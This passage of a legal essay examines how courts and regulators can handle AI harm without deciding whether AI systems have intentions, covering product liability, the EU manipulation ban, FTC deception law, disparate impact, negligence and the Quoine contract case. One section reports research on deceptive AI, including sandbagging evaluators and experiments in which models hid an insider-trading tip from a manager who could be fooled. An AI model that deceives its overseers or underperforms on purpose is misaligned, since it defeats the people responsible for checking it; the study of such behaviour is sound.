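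Courts have already considered whether animals can be products. In 1980 an Illinois court held that breeding pigs were not products, because their condition could change after they left the seller. In 1985 an Oregon appeals court held that a pet shop's rabid skunk was a product. Neither decision depended on whether animals have intentions. The Illinois court's concern also applies to an AI agent that learns from its users, since a customer who spends a year rewarding shortcuts has helped to create the danger. The Directive allows courts to consider the effects of this learning and to reduce the award for the customer's own fault.

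A stronger objection to treating AI systems as products would be that a being with interests of its own should not be sold. Proof that an AI system has intentions would not establish this objection, because an agent could have intentions without having interests of its own. If AI systems turned out to matter morally, selling them might be wrong, and "product" would be a bad name for them. Even then, the dental practice would have lost its X-rays, and the developer would have been the one that could have made deleted files recoverable for $12 a year.

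## Safety rules written in terms of effects

The dental practice could sue only after it had lost its X-rays. Safety rules can apply earlier, by forbidding products likely to have a certain effect or by setting a performance standard that a product must meet before anyone may use it. A car fails its emissions test if the exhaust contains too much carbon monoxide, and the inspector doesn't need to know why. The European Union has written a rule of this kind for AI systems that manipulate people. Rules on misleading sales practices, hiring and self-driving cars work similarly.

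### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025. The first draft, from 2021, covered only systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort someone's behavior. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts, later changes added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to cases where the distortion is a mere effect that nobody aimed at. The final text has four conditions:

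- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
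- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The second condition still includes the word "purposefully", even though "or the effect" seems to make intention unnecessary. A company could argue that software without purposes cannot do anything purposefully, and that its own staff never meant to manipulate anyone.

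The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) reject this argument. They define purposefully manipulative techniques as those that "are designed or objectively aim to influence, alter, or control" behavior in ways that undermine a person's free choice. The ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, because a model can learn to manipulate from its training data or from the higher ratings that manipulated people give it. The guidelines list deceptive techniques separately, which suggests that "purposefully" applies only to manipulation.

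One of the Commission's examples is a wellness chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and urges them to exercise excessively without resting or drinking water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions. An authority would examine the conversations, what the users did and what the provider did to prevent harm. It would not need to decide whether the chatbot meant to harm anyone. The ban's purpose, protecting people's autonomy and well-being, also concerns the users, so the rule is stable on the Commission's reading.

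An exception in the guidelines could make intention relevant again. The guidelines exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company took precautions, and they treat most hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) in the same way. Suppose an insurance chatbot sells more policies when it frightens elderly customers. The company could say the fear was incidental because none of its staff wanted it. According to the European Commission, however, the objective can also belong to the system itself, so a court might have to decide what the chatbot was aiming at. The court could check whether the frightening messages became more common as they increased sales, without deciding whether the chatbot wanted anything.

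A greater risk is that a court will not follow the guidelines, which are not binding. A judge could give both "purposefully" and "effect" a meaning by requiring that a human chose the technique, but not that they intended its result. Manipulation that a model had learned by itself would then be legal under Article 5. Under the guidelines, authorities should also interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, and a company's lawyers would quote that passage. The Commission's reading protects people better, but the legislators could have removed the doubt by deleting "purposefully."

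### Deceptive practices in American consumer law

To win a fraud case in an American court, a buyer normally has to prove that the seller knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove an intent to deceive. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices.

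In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed small checks, usually for $3.50, that looked like rebates. Fine print explained that anyone who deposited the check was agreeing to pay a monthly fee for internet access. About 225,000 people and small businesses deposited one, and fewer than 1% of those the company billed ever used the service. A federal appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print was true. The low usage was good evidence that most customers had not realized they were buying the service.

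Suppose a camping shop's chatbot tells customers a tent is waterproof, when it only withstands light showers. The FTC would have to prove that the chatbot said so, that a reasonable customer would believe it and that the claim affected the decision to buy. A customer who sued for fraud would have a much harder case, because nobody at the shop knew about the statement. Her lawyer would have to argue that the chatbot knew it was false and that its knowledge counted as the shop's.

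The FTC's rule has the same justification whether or not the chatbot knew its claim was false. In both cases, a customer with a wet sleeping bag has lost just as much, and the shop can correct the chatbot.

Knowledge matters again when the FTC seeks money. To collect civil penalties for a breach of one of its rules, it must show that the company knew, or should be taken to have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. An executive generally has to repay consumers personally only if he knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth or avoided finding out. Both tests concern what people or companies knew, so a chatbot's state of mind would matter only if a judge counted it as the company's.

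### Disparate impact in hiring

American employment law has separate rules for intentional discrimination and discriminatory effects. In a disparate-treatment case, a worker must prove that the employer treated her worse because of her race, sex or another protected characteristic. In a disparate-impact case, she challenges a practice that applies to everyone but disadvantages one group, and she doesn't have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate.

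The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements had little to do with performing the jobs and excluded a larger share of Black applicants than white applicants. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had been concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Congress added the doctrine to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

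Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for jobs at a warehouse, and an AI screener decides who gets an interview. It gives lower scores to applicants with employment gaps, which are more common among women because they more often stop work to care for children. The vendor also has a version that ignores gaps.

| Screener | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
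| Counts employment gaps | 120 of 200 (60%) | 63 of 150 (42%) | 70% |
| Ignores employment gaps | 114 of 200 (57%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 88% |

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The first screener fails because it passed fewer than the 72 women the rule required. The rule is only a rough guide. If six of ten men and four of ten women pass a test, the women's rate is 67% of the men's, but one more successful woman would raise it to 83%. Courts therefore also consider whether the difference could be due to chance. With the warehouse's numbers, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times.

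The employer can still defend the screener by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the women can win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact on women. The version that ignores gaps would qualify as such an alternative if the people it selects do the job as well. The court never has to decide whether the screener was prejudiced against women.

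A disparate-treatment claim would be much harder to prove, because the warehouse's managers may not have known that gaps counted. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant pursue a disparate-impact claim against a company whose software screens job applications. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that the company meant its software to discriminate.

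The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate-impact claims. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional.

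Other agencies followed. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes how the federal personnel office removed references to those guidelines from its hiring regulations on July 31. Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported the FTC's retreat on August 11. The agency argued that it has no authority to bring discrimination cases without specific discriminatory intent, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC planned to rescind most of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

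Title VII has not changed. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law. The DOJ's opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stopped testing its screener because of the opinion could lose a private suit.

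The opinion would also bring intention back into the doctrine. The Office of Legal Counsel regards disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intentional discrimination, so it would limit liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood" of such discrimination. It would presume that employers' requirements are job-related and would require only that they have a rational business purpose.

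On that view, the women at the warehouse would probably lose if the managers had bought the screener in good faith and the screener had no intentions, because there would be no hidden motive to uncover. If AI systems do have intentions, the women's lawyer could reply that the statistics had exposed the screener as a real discriminator, and the court would have to decide whether its motive counted. The rule would then no longer be stable or neutral on whether AI systems have intentions, as it is under *Griggs*.

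The Office of Legal Counsel argues that holding employers liable for statistics alone pushes them to make decisions based on race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had itself discriminated illegally when it discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The worry is reasonable, since the simplest way to bring the warehouse's screener up to 80% would be to give every woman extra points.

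Ignoring employment gaps seems much less objectionable, because the screener would then treat every applicant alike. But the opinion counts even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and suggests that the same reasoning applies to sex. A vendor could therefore safely drop employment gaps to improve its predictions, but might be discriminating if it made the same change to help women.

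### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a level of performance that a car must meet before the government can authorize it to drive itself on the road. The car must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a person watching the road. The government must also publish safety principles designed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

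Requiring a self-driving car to be as safe as a careful, competent driver sets a higher standard than requiring it to match the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose that drivers overall cause 50 injuries per 100 million miles and careful, competent ones cause 30. A self-driving car that caused 40 would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would not meet the standard.

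It is difficult to show in advance that a self-driving car meets a safety rule written in terms of effects. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. At that level of confidence, the fleet would have to drive 600 million miles without killing anyone just to show that it was no worse than the present average. Regulators have to rely on simulations, test tracks and data about minor crashes, and keep monitoring the cars after authorizing them.

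The Act also moves responsibility for how an authorized car drives itself from the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", to an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer. While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from how it drives, but must still insure it and take over when it gives a proper warning. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the fault, or withdraw the car's authorization.

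The company is responsible whether the car malfunctioned or decided not to stop, because it put the car forward as safe. The user-in-charge is immune in either case because she was not driving. Both reasons hold even if the car has intentions. The Act makes it a crime to give the regulator false or misleading safety information, but only people and companies do that. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

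An overall injury rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose a self-driving car injures half as many people as careful drivers do, but in several of those cases it steered into a cyclist to spare its passengers. A regulator could set a separate limit on injuries to cyclists, but many people would still feel that steering into a cyclist is a different kind of wrong from failing to see one.

### Wrongs that seem to depend on intention

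Some wrongs seem impossible to define without referring to intention. *Manipulative Actions* (1996), by the philosopher Robert Noggle, describes manipulation as an attempt to lead someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals the manipulator thinks they should meet. If that is right, a rule about effects is not really about manipulation and may also forbid innocent persuasion.

Suppose two banks each use a chatbot to sell the same investment fund, and each chatbot persuades 30% of customers to move their savings into it. The first explains the fees and risks accurately. The second works out which customers were recently widowed and tells them that their spouse would have wanted them to invest. The fund later loses half its value. Under a rule based only on the transfers and losses, a regulator would have to ban both chatbots or neither.

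The banks' regulator is arguably measuring the wrong effect, because Article 5(1)(a) requires an impaired ability to make an informed decision, not just a changed decision. The regulator could ask customers afterwards what the fund charges and how much they could lose. Most of the first bank's customers would know, but many of the second bank's would not. This test distinguishes the two banks, but accurate information can also impair judgment. A customer who learns that her pension is at risk may be too frightened to think clearly about anything else she is told.

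The regulator can also examine how the chatbot gets its results. The European Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation mainly by whether the system is open about what it does, gives accurate information and has people's consent where that matters. A language course may use subliminal cues if its students know about them and freely agree. A shop manipulates customers if it secretly reads their emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. An inspector can find these facts in the design and the records. The Commission also says that manipulation often aims to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense, but an inspector could check who gained and who lost instead of judging aims.

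A third possibility is to accept that the rule will cover some innocent conduct. Speed limits apply to skilled drivers on empty roads, and few people think that makes them unjust. The comparison is persuasive when the consequence is an order to change a chatbot, but much less so when the company is fined €35 million and publicly labeled a manipulator. The requirement of significant harm reduces the problem, since it excludes most ordinary advertising.

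Rules about effects can also miss failed attempts. A chatbot that sends fraudulent investment offers too clumsy for anyone to believe doesn't change anyone's behavior. Article 5 could still apply because it also covers systems with a manipulative objective, but only if significant harm is reasonably likely. In most such cases, a human swindler wrote the chatbot's instructions, and ordinary fraud law covers the swindler's attempt.

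### "Deception" in AI safety documents

Documents on AI safety often use words about minds. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which helps developers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act, lists deception among the possible sources of a loss of human control. It also tells developers to guard against models that deceive their evaluators by underperforming on purpose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use similar language.

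The Code's glossary treats deception as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Many researchers prefer definitions like this. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) sets aside whether intentions exist, and counts an AI system as deceptive if its signals lead people to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system. But it is unclear what could benefit a piece of software. A regulator could replace "benefit" with something measurable, such as the score the system is trained to increase or the operator's profit.

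Removing mental terms from a definition takes care. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls one earlier definition functional, even though it requires the deceiver to act "intentionally" and not to believe what the victim believes. The paper's own definition for algorithms is better. It counts an algorithm as deceptive if it causes someone to accept a false statement as true and does not itself operate as though the statement were true. For example, a hotel's booking agent tells a customer that only one room is left while it goes on selling rooms from a stock of twenty, which the booking records are enough to prove.

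*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* objects that a system without beliefs cannot really mislead anyone, and that the case for worrying about deceptive AI depends on intention. People fear a scheming model more than a faulty one because they expect the scheming model to find a way around each new safeguard. A definition based on past false statements doesn't capture that expectation, but an evaluator can test for this behavior by adding a safeguard and seeing whether the false statements continue in another form.

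Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives an example of how behavior can mislead an observer. A program tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit. But the second toss does not depend on the first, so nothing in the program selects the denial because it would fool someone.

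Shkolnikov then tested two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, a model read an equipment log and answered a yes-or-no question about it. The model's scores usually favored the true answer, but random sampling could still select the false one. When the settings allowed this, about one answer in five was false.

Another experiment comes closer to what people ordinarily mean by deception. Gemma and Qwen each played a trading system that had bought shares after a secret tip about a merger and had to tell a manager, Amy, whether it had received such information. The models' answers depended partly on whether Amy could be fooled. Hiding the tip brought no financial advantage, but Gemma's preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not already know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

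Shkolnikov concludes that behavioral definitions are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to show why a model said something. Even the result with Amy doesn't show that the model had a deceptive objective of its own, because the objective could have come from the prompt or the training data. In another test, telling the model exactly how to conceal the tip increased concealment more than giving it only a motive did, by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov regards the Hugging Face break-in as strong evidence of a control risk but not of malicious agency.

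These doubts matter little for a safety rule, which needs only the classification of risks, but they matter far more to a prosecutor who wants to accuse a model of lying. The experiment with Amy also suggests a better way to separate deception from error than the Commission's word "incidental". A chatbot that is simply mistaken should be wrong about equally often whatever the customer knows. If it makes more false statements when the customer can't detect them, a regulator could treat those statements as deceptive without deciding whether the chatbot believed anything.

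Such a test would be easy to manipulate. When Shkolnikov worded the question positively, Amy's ignorance made a difference of 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, but negative wording reduced those differences to 8 points and 1 point. A developer that could choose the wording could make almost any model look honest, so the regulator would have to fix the questions in advance and keep them secret. It would also have to compare the results with records of ordinary use, in case the model behaves better when it detects a test. Shkolnikov measured the models' preferences from their internal scores, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. For a closed model, the regulator would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

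## Reasonable care and other outward standards

A regulator can count how many customers a chatbot misled, but a court hearing one injured person's claim usually has to decide whether somebody took reasonable care. The defendant in the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837) had built a haystack close to his neighbor's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack and the cottages burned. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgment, but the judges held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent man.

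Reasonable care is an objective standard because it measures a person's conduct regardless of what they thought. Ramakrishnan expects tort law to be the main means of governing advanced AI until legislatures regulate it more strictly, and defends negligence, with qualifications, for that purpose.

### The case for objective standards

Ayres and Balkin base their proposal for objective standards on four premises:

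1. Present AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do.
2. Where liability depends on intention, people could therefore escape it by using a program.
3. Courts examine a defendant's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty, and programs have no liberty to protect.
4. Programs are technologies that people use, so the people who design, deploy and use them are the ones to hold responsible.

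They conclude that the law should hold those people to objective standards.

The third premise comes from free speech law. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making threats, prosecutors must show that he was at least aware that others might see his messages as threatening. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people who fear a mistaken prosecution will keep quiet even when their speech is lawful. A program does not fear prosecution, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

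Two proposed strategies would let a court judge harm caused by an AI agent without deciding whether the agent has intentions. Suppose an agent that manages an office building locks every door at 8 p.m. and traps a cleaner inside until morning. False imprisonment is an intentional wrong, so a claim would normally require proof of intent. Under the first strategy, the court presumes that the agent intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Locking an occupied building foreseeably confines people, so the court treats the agent as having meant to confine the cleaner, and the building's operator is liable. Under the second strategy, the court sets a standard of conduct and decides whether the operator took reasonable care, for example by installing a sensor to detect people.

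Ayres and Balkin call these strategies mirror images, but they can lead to different results. A person can usually recover for false imprisonment without having suffered any injury, while a negligence claim normally requires one. If the cleaner came to no harm overnight, only the first strategy would help her.

Ayres and Balkin's main example of the second strategy is defamation. A user asks a chatbot to list a man's crimes, and it invents several. If the man is a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that whoever made the statement knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for malice in a language model. They also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because journalists are supposed to check their sources before publishing and language models do not work that way. They compare the chatbot to a product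 with a design defect. Its developer would be liable for carelessness in choosing training data, testing the model, filtering its output or fixing known problems.

Users would have duties too. Someone who prompts a chatbot for damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, would count as acting with actual malice. Other users should take reasonable steps to check what the chatbot tells them before they publish it.

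A lawsuit that Ayres and Balkin cite shows that a reasonable-care standard may give victims little protection. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organization. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, finding among other things that the company had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them, and that releasing a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes is not negligent in itself.

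### If AI systems do have intentions

Ayres and Balkin state their first premise without arguing for it, and Cappelen and Dever would reject it. Most of the argument does not depend on that premise.

Even if AI systems have intentions, people could still escape liability by using them, as OpenAI probably would under the hacking statute. The second premise is exaggerated in one respect, since someone who sends an agent to commit a crime intends the crime himself.

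The fourth premise also holds if AI agents have intentions. Employees have intentions, and their employers still pay for harm they do in the course of their work. Ayres and Balkin rely on this comparison when they argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. That reason for holding the operator responsible is just as good if the AI agent has intentions.

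The premise about liberty is weaker because the people behind an AI system have a claim to political freedom, and an objective standard can make them more cautious about lawful speech. For example, if a voter asks a chatbot whether a senator has a criminal record, a developer that is liable for careless mistakes may make the chatbot refuse to answer, even when the answer is true and important. This problem doesn't depend on whether the AI has intentions, since an agent could have intentions without having any claim to political freedom.

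Ayres and Balkin consider the argument that listeners have a right to receive information. They reply that the law generally gives speech the same protection whether it starts from the speaker's rights or the listener's. A newspaper that knowingly defames a senator cannot defend itself by saying that its readers wanted the story. The example shows that listeners' rights do not add protection, but it doesn't explain why readers should have less protection when a program writes the sentence. Under the proposal, a newspaper that printed a false claim about the senator would be liable only for actual malice, while a developer whose chatbot made the same claim would be liable for carelessness. A supporter could answer that a developer can test millions of answers in advance, which no newspaper can do with its reporters.

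A further difficulty with Ayres and Balkin's proposal is that it could make an engineer criminally liable for an oversight. Where a human would have to act purposely, knowingly or recklessly to be liable, they would require reasonable care from the people behind an AI program. The proposal is much easier to accept in civil law, which covers both of their worked examples, defamation and copyright. In copyright, they would let an AI company rely on fair use only if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent infringement, such as using filters that block long copied passages.

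The two strategies fare differently if the first premise is false and AI agents do have intentions. A standard of conduct applies to the operator of the office building, so it works the same way whether or not the agent has a mind. An ascribed intention, however, could conflict with a real one. The operator's lawyer might argue that the agent only wanted to keep burglars out and believed the building was empty. If the court allows that rebuttal, it has to decide what the agent believed. Lawmakers can avoid this by making the presumption conclusive, a choice they also face with statutory presumptions of a mental state. They would then need a reason for ignoring the agent's real aims, and it would be better to argue that those aims are hard to prove than that they don't exist.

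### Harm that nobody could have predicted

A reasonable person guards against harm that she can foresee, so a developer sued for negligence can reply that the harm was unforeseeable. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a patient with a critical heart condition down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error arose from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated it.

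AI systems may well act in ways that their developers neither program nor entirely foresee, as Herbosch (2025) says in *Liability for AI Agents*. But Abungu replies that the law should require only the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact path to it. For example, anyone could foresee that an agent that schedules operations might delay a patient who cannot wait. According to Abungu, Herbosch also thinks it is enough if the type of harm was foreseeable.

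Courts have long reasoned this way about some injuries. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, where it exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, an English court ruled against a factory worker who was burned when a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid and the liquid erupted. A splash was foreseeable, but the judges treated the eruption as a different danger.

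American courts can consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence case. The judge decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. The jury then decides whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote from the carelessness. States differ most on the question of duty. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from that question, while courts in New York examine the particular facts closely, as Abungu explains. The same claim could therefore reach a jury in Arizona but fail before trial in New York.

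Abungu's main reform is meant for states like New York. When judges there decide whether a developer owed a duty, they would treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. The family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error. The reform wouldn't cover purely financial losses. Juries would still decide the other two questions, so the developer could persuade them that it had tested the agent properly, or that the death came about through too strange a chain of events. But a judge could no longer use the second argument to dismiss the case before a jury heard it.

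The justification is that developers chose the unpredictability. They could build simpler models whose workings people can follow, but they prefer models that perform better and are harder to explain. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as an excuse. A developer could answer that no simple, transparent program can run a hospital's schedule, so its choice was between selling an unpredictable agent and selling none. But that answer also weakens the excuse, because a company that sells an agent knowing it will sometimes behave unexpectedly has foreseen unexpected behavior, even if it can't say what form it will take.

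Abungu also discusses an objection by the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who doubt that liability for unforeseeable harm can make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that it could encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models. A developer that cannot predict the agent's next mistake can also take cheaper general precautions, such as requiring a nurse to approve any delay for a heart patient.

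Like Ayres and Balkin, Abungu assumes that AI agents do not yet have mental states, but the proposal doesn't depend on that assumption. The developer owes the same duty, for the same reason, whether the error is a malfunction in an agent without intentions or misalignment in an agent that delayed the patient on purpose to meet a target for the number of operations.

### The developer's care or the machine's

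Ryan Abbott, a law professor, argued in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that courts should judge an AI agent's own performance rather than the care taken by the people who built it. Once a manufacturer had shown that its machine was safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would replace strict product liability with negligence. Courts would then compare what the machine did with what a reasonable person would have done, and the manufacturer would pay if the machine fell short. Abbott wants to encourage businesses to use machines that are safer than people. When such machines are common, courts might hold people to the machines' standard.

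Courts can reach opposite results depending on whether they judge the developer's conduct or the agent's. Suppose a doctor writes "urgent" in the comments box of a referral, and the hospital's agent ignores it. Any competent clerk would have noticed the word, but the developer had tested the agent on 50,000 past referrals without seeing this error. The patient loses if the court judges the developer, which was careful, but wins if it judges the agent by the clerk's standard.

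Suppose the agent misses a subtle pattern in a patient's blood results that no competent clerk would have spotted. The developer had skipped a routine test that would have revealed the weakness, and an inexpensive alert would have fixed it. This patient wins if the court judges the developer's conduct, but not if it compares the agent with a clerk.

The first patient has the stronger claim to a rule that judges the agent. If the hospital had kept its human clerk, it would have had to pay for her carelessness, and under Ayres and Balkin's principle, replacing her should not reduce what it owes patients. Ayres and Balkin are inconsistent in their approach. They refuse to compare a chatbot with a journalist, but they say that a company using AI to perform the duties of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, must give its clients the highest care, as a human would have to.

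If each decision is judged separately, the hospital or the developer pays only for the agent's careless mistakes, so they already pay less when it makes fewer of them. A developer might object, like the maker of the medical chatbot, that its agent makes fewer mistakes than people do, but neither the developer nor the hospital needs an additional defence based on averages.

To judge the agent's performance, a court needs a record of what information the agent had and what it did with it, not a theory of its mind. Even if the agent understood the word "urgent" and deliberately ignored it, the first patient still wins, because no reasonable clerk would have done that either. The second patient's case shows why the agent's performance should not be the only test. Machines can check things that clerks cannot, and a developer that carelessly fails to use that ability should not escape liability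 because a human would have done no better. Courts could let patients base a claim on carelessness in either the agent's performance or the developer's work.

### Contracts between programs

Contract law also relies on outward conduct. Under the statute on electronic agents, the bakery chain had to pay for the flour its agent ordered, even though no human had read the terms. English judges long ago reached a similar result for ticket machines by treating the owner as making an offer when he sets the machine up to take money.

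However, a party can sometimes escape a contract by proving a mistake, and that defence can depend on what the other side knew. The leading case on contracts made by programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the standing offers that kept trading active on it. B2C2 traded there using software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen.

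On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make matching changes to its own pricing program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. By April 19 few orders were left on the exchange, and its software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether might not be able to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

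Boonen had given his software a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders to calculate a price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in thirteen trades. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

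Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But both sides had traded through programs while nobody was watching, so it was unclear whose knowledge counted.

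Four of the five judges held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), and the judges reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer set it to do. They therefore asked whether Boonen had written the software knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything that he or whoever was running the software had learned before the trades.

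The trial judge found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that Boonen thought it unlikely anyone would trade at that price. The majority accepted these findings. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the contracts. The trades were valid, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

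Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. The answer seemed obvious to him, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades.

The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human checking trades that both sides had agreed to leave to their programs. This was a reasonable objection, since the traders could have asked for a right to review unusual trades and did not. But accepting the ordinary risks of automated trading does not obviously mean accepting a price 250 times the market rate after an equipment failure. Mance's approach would also have let a court refuse to reverse a trade if an innocent third party had since bought the coins.

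The programmer's state of mind was a workable test because Boonen had typed in the price and could explain why. An AI model learns its behavior in training, so often nobody can explain it. Suppose a firm trains a trading agent to maximize profit, and the agent learns to quote absurd prices whenever another trader's system seems to be failing. None of the firm's programmers chose that tactic or knew about it. If a court looks only at what they knew, the firm keeps the money, although its agent exploits mistakes far more systematically than Boonen's software did.

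Calling a program deterministic does not solve this problem, because a trained model can be set to always give the same output for the same input, and its programmers may still be unable to predict that output. The Singapore Court of Appeal treated repeating an output as the same thing as following a programmer's choice, which was reasonable for Boonen's software but would be wrong for the trading agent.

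The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". If the trading agent has no knowledge or intentions, then under the programmer test nobody knew about the mistake, and the trades stand. If the agent does know that the other system is failing, the losing trader will argue that the agent's knowledge should count as the firm's. To rule on the defence of mistake, the court would then have to decide what the agent knew and whether that knowledge binds the firm, although contract law can otherwise bind the parties without examining a program's mind.

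The majority's test partly solves this problem because it covers knowledge acquired after the programming. A manager who saw in the trading records that the agent profited from other people's breakdowns, and left it running for that reason, could not rely on the programmers' ignorance. Avoiding records that he suspected would show this would not help him either, since Singapore courts treat deliberate blindness as actual knowledge. But if he had no reason to suspect this, the firm would still keep the money.

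Mance's test would let the losing trader reverse the deal in all of these cases, because a reasonable trader would recognize the price as a mistake whatever the agent or its programmers knew. The disadvantage is that a firm whose agent made an unusually large profit overnight could not be sure of keeping it.

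## Animals and dangerous instruments

Animals are the closest old precedent for AI agents because they also act on their own. When a dog bites someone, the victim cannot sue the dog, and the law has never settled whether dogs mean any harm. Courts have still had to decide who pays for the injury.

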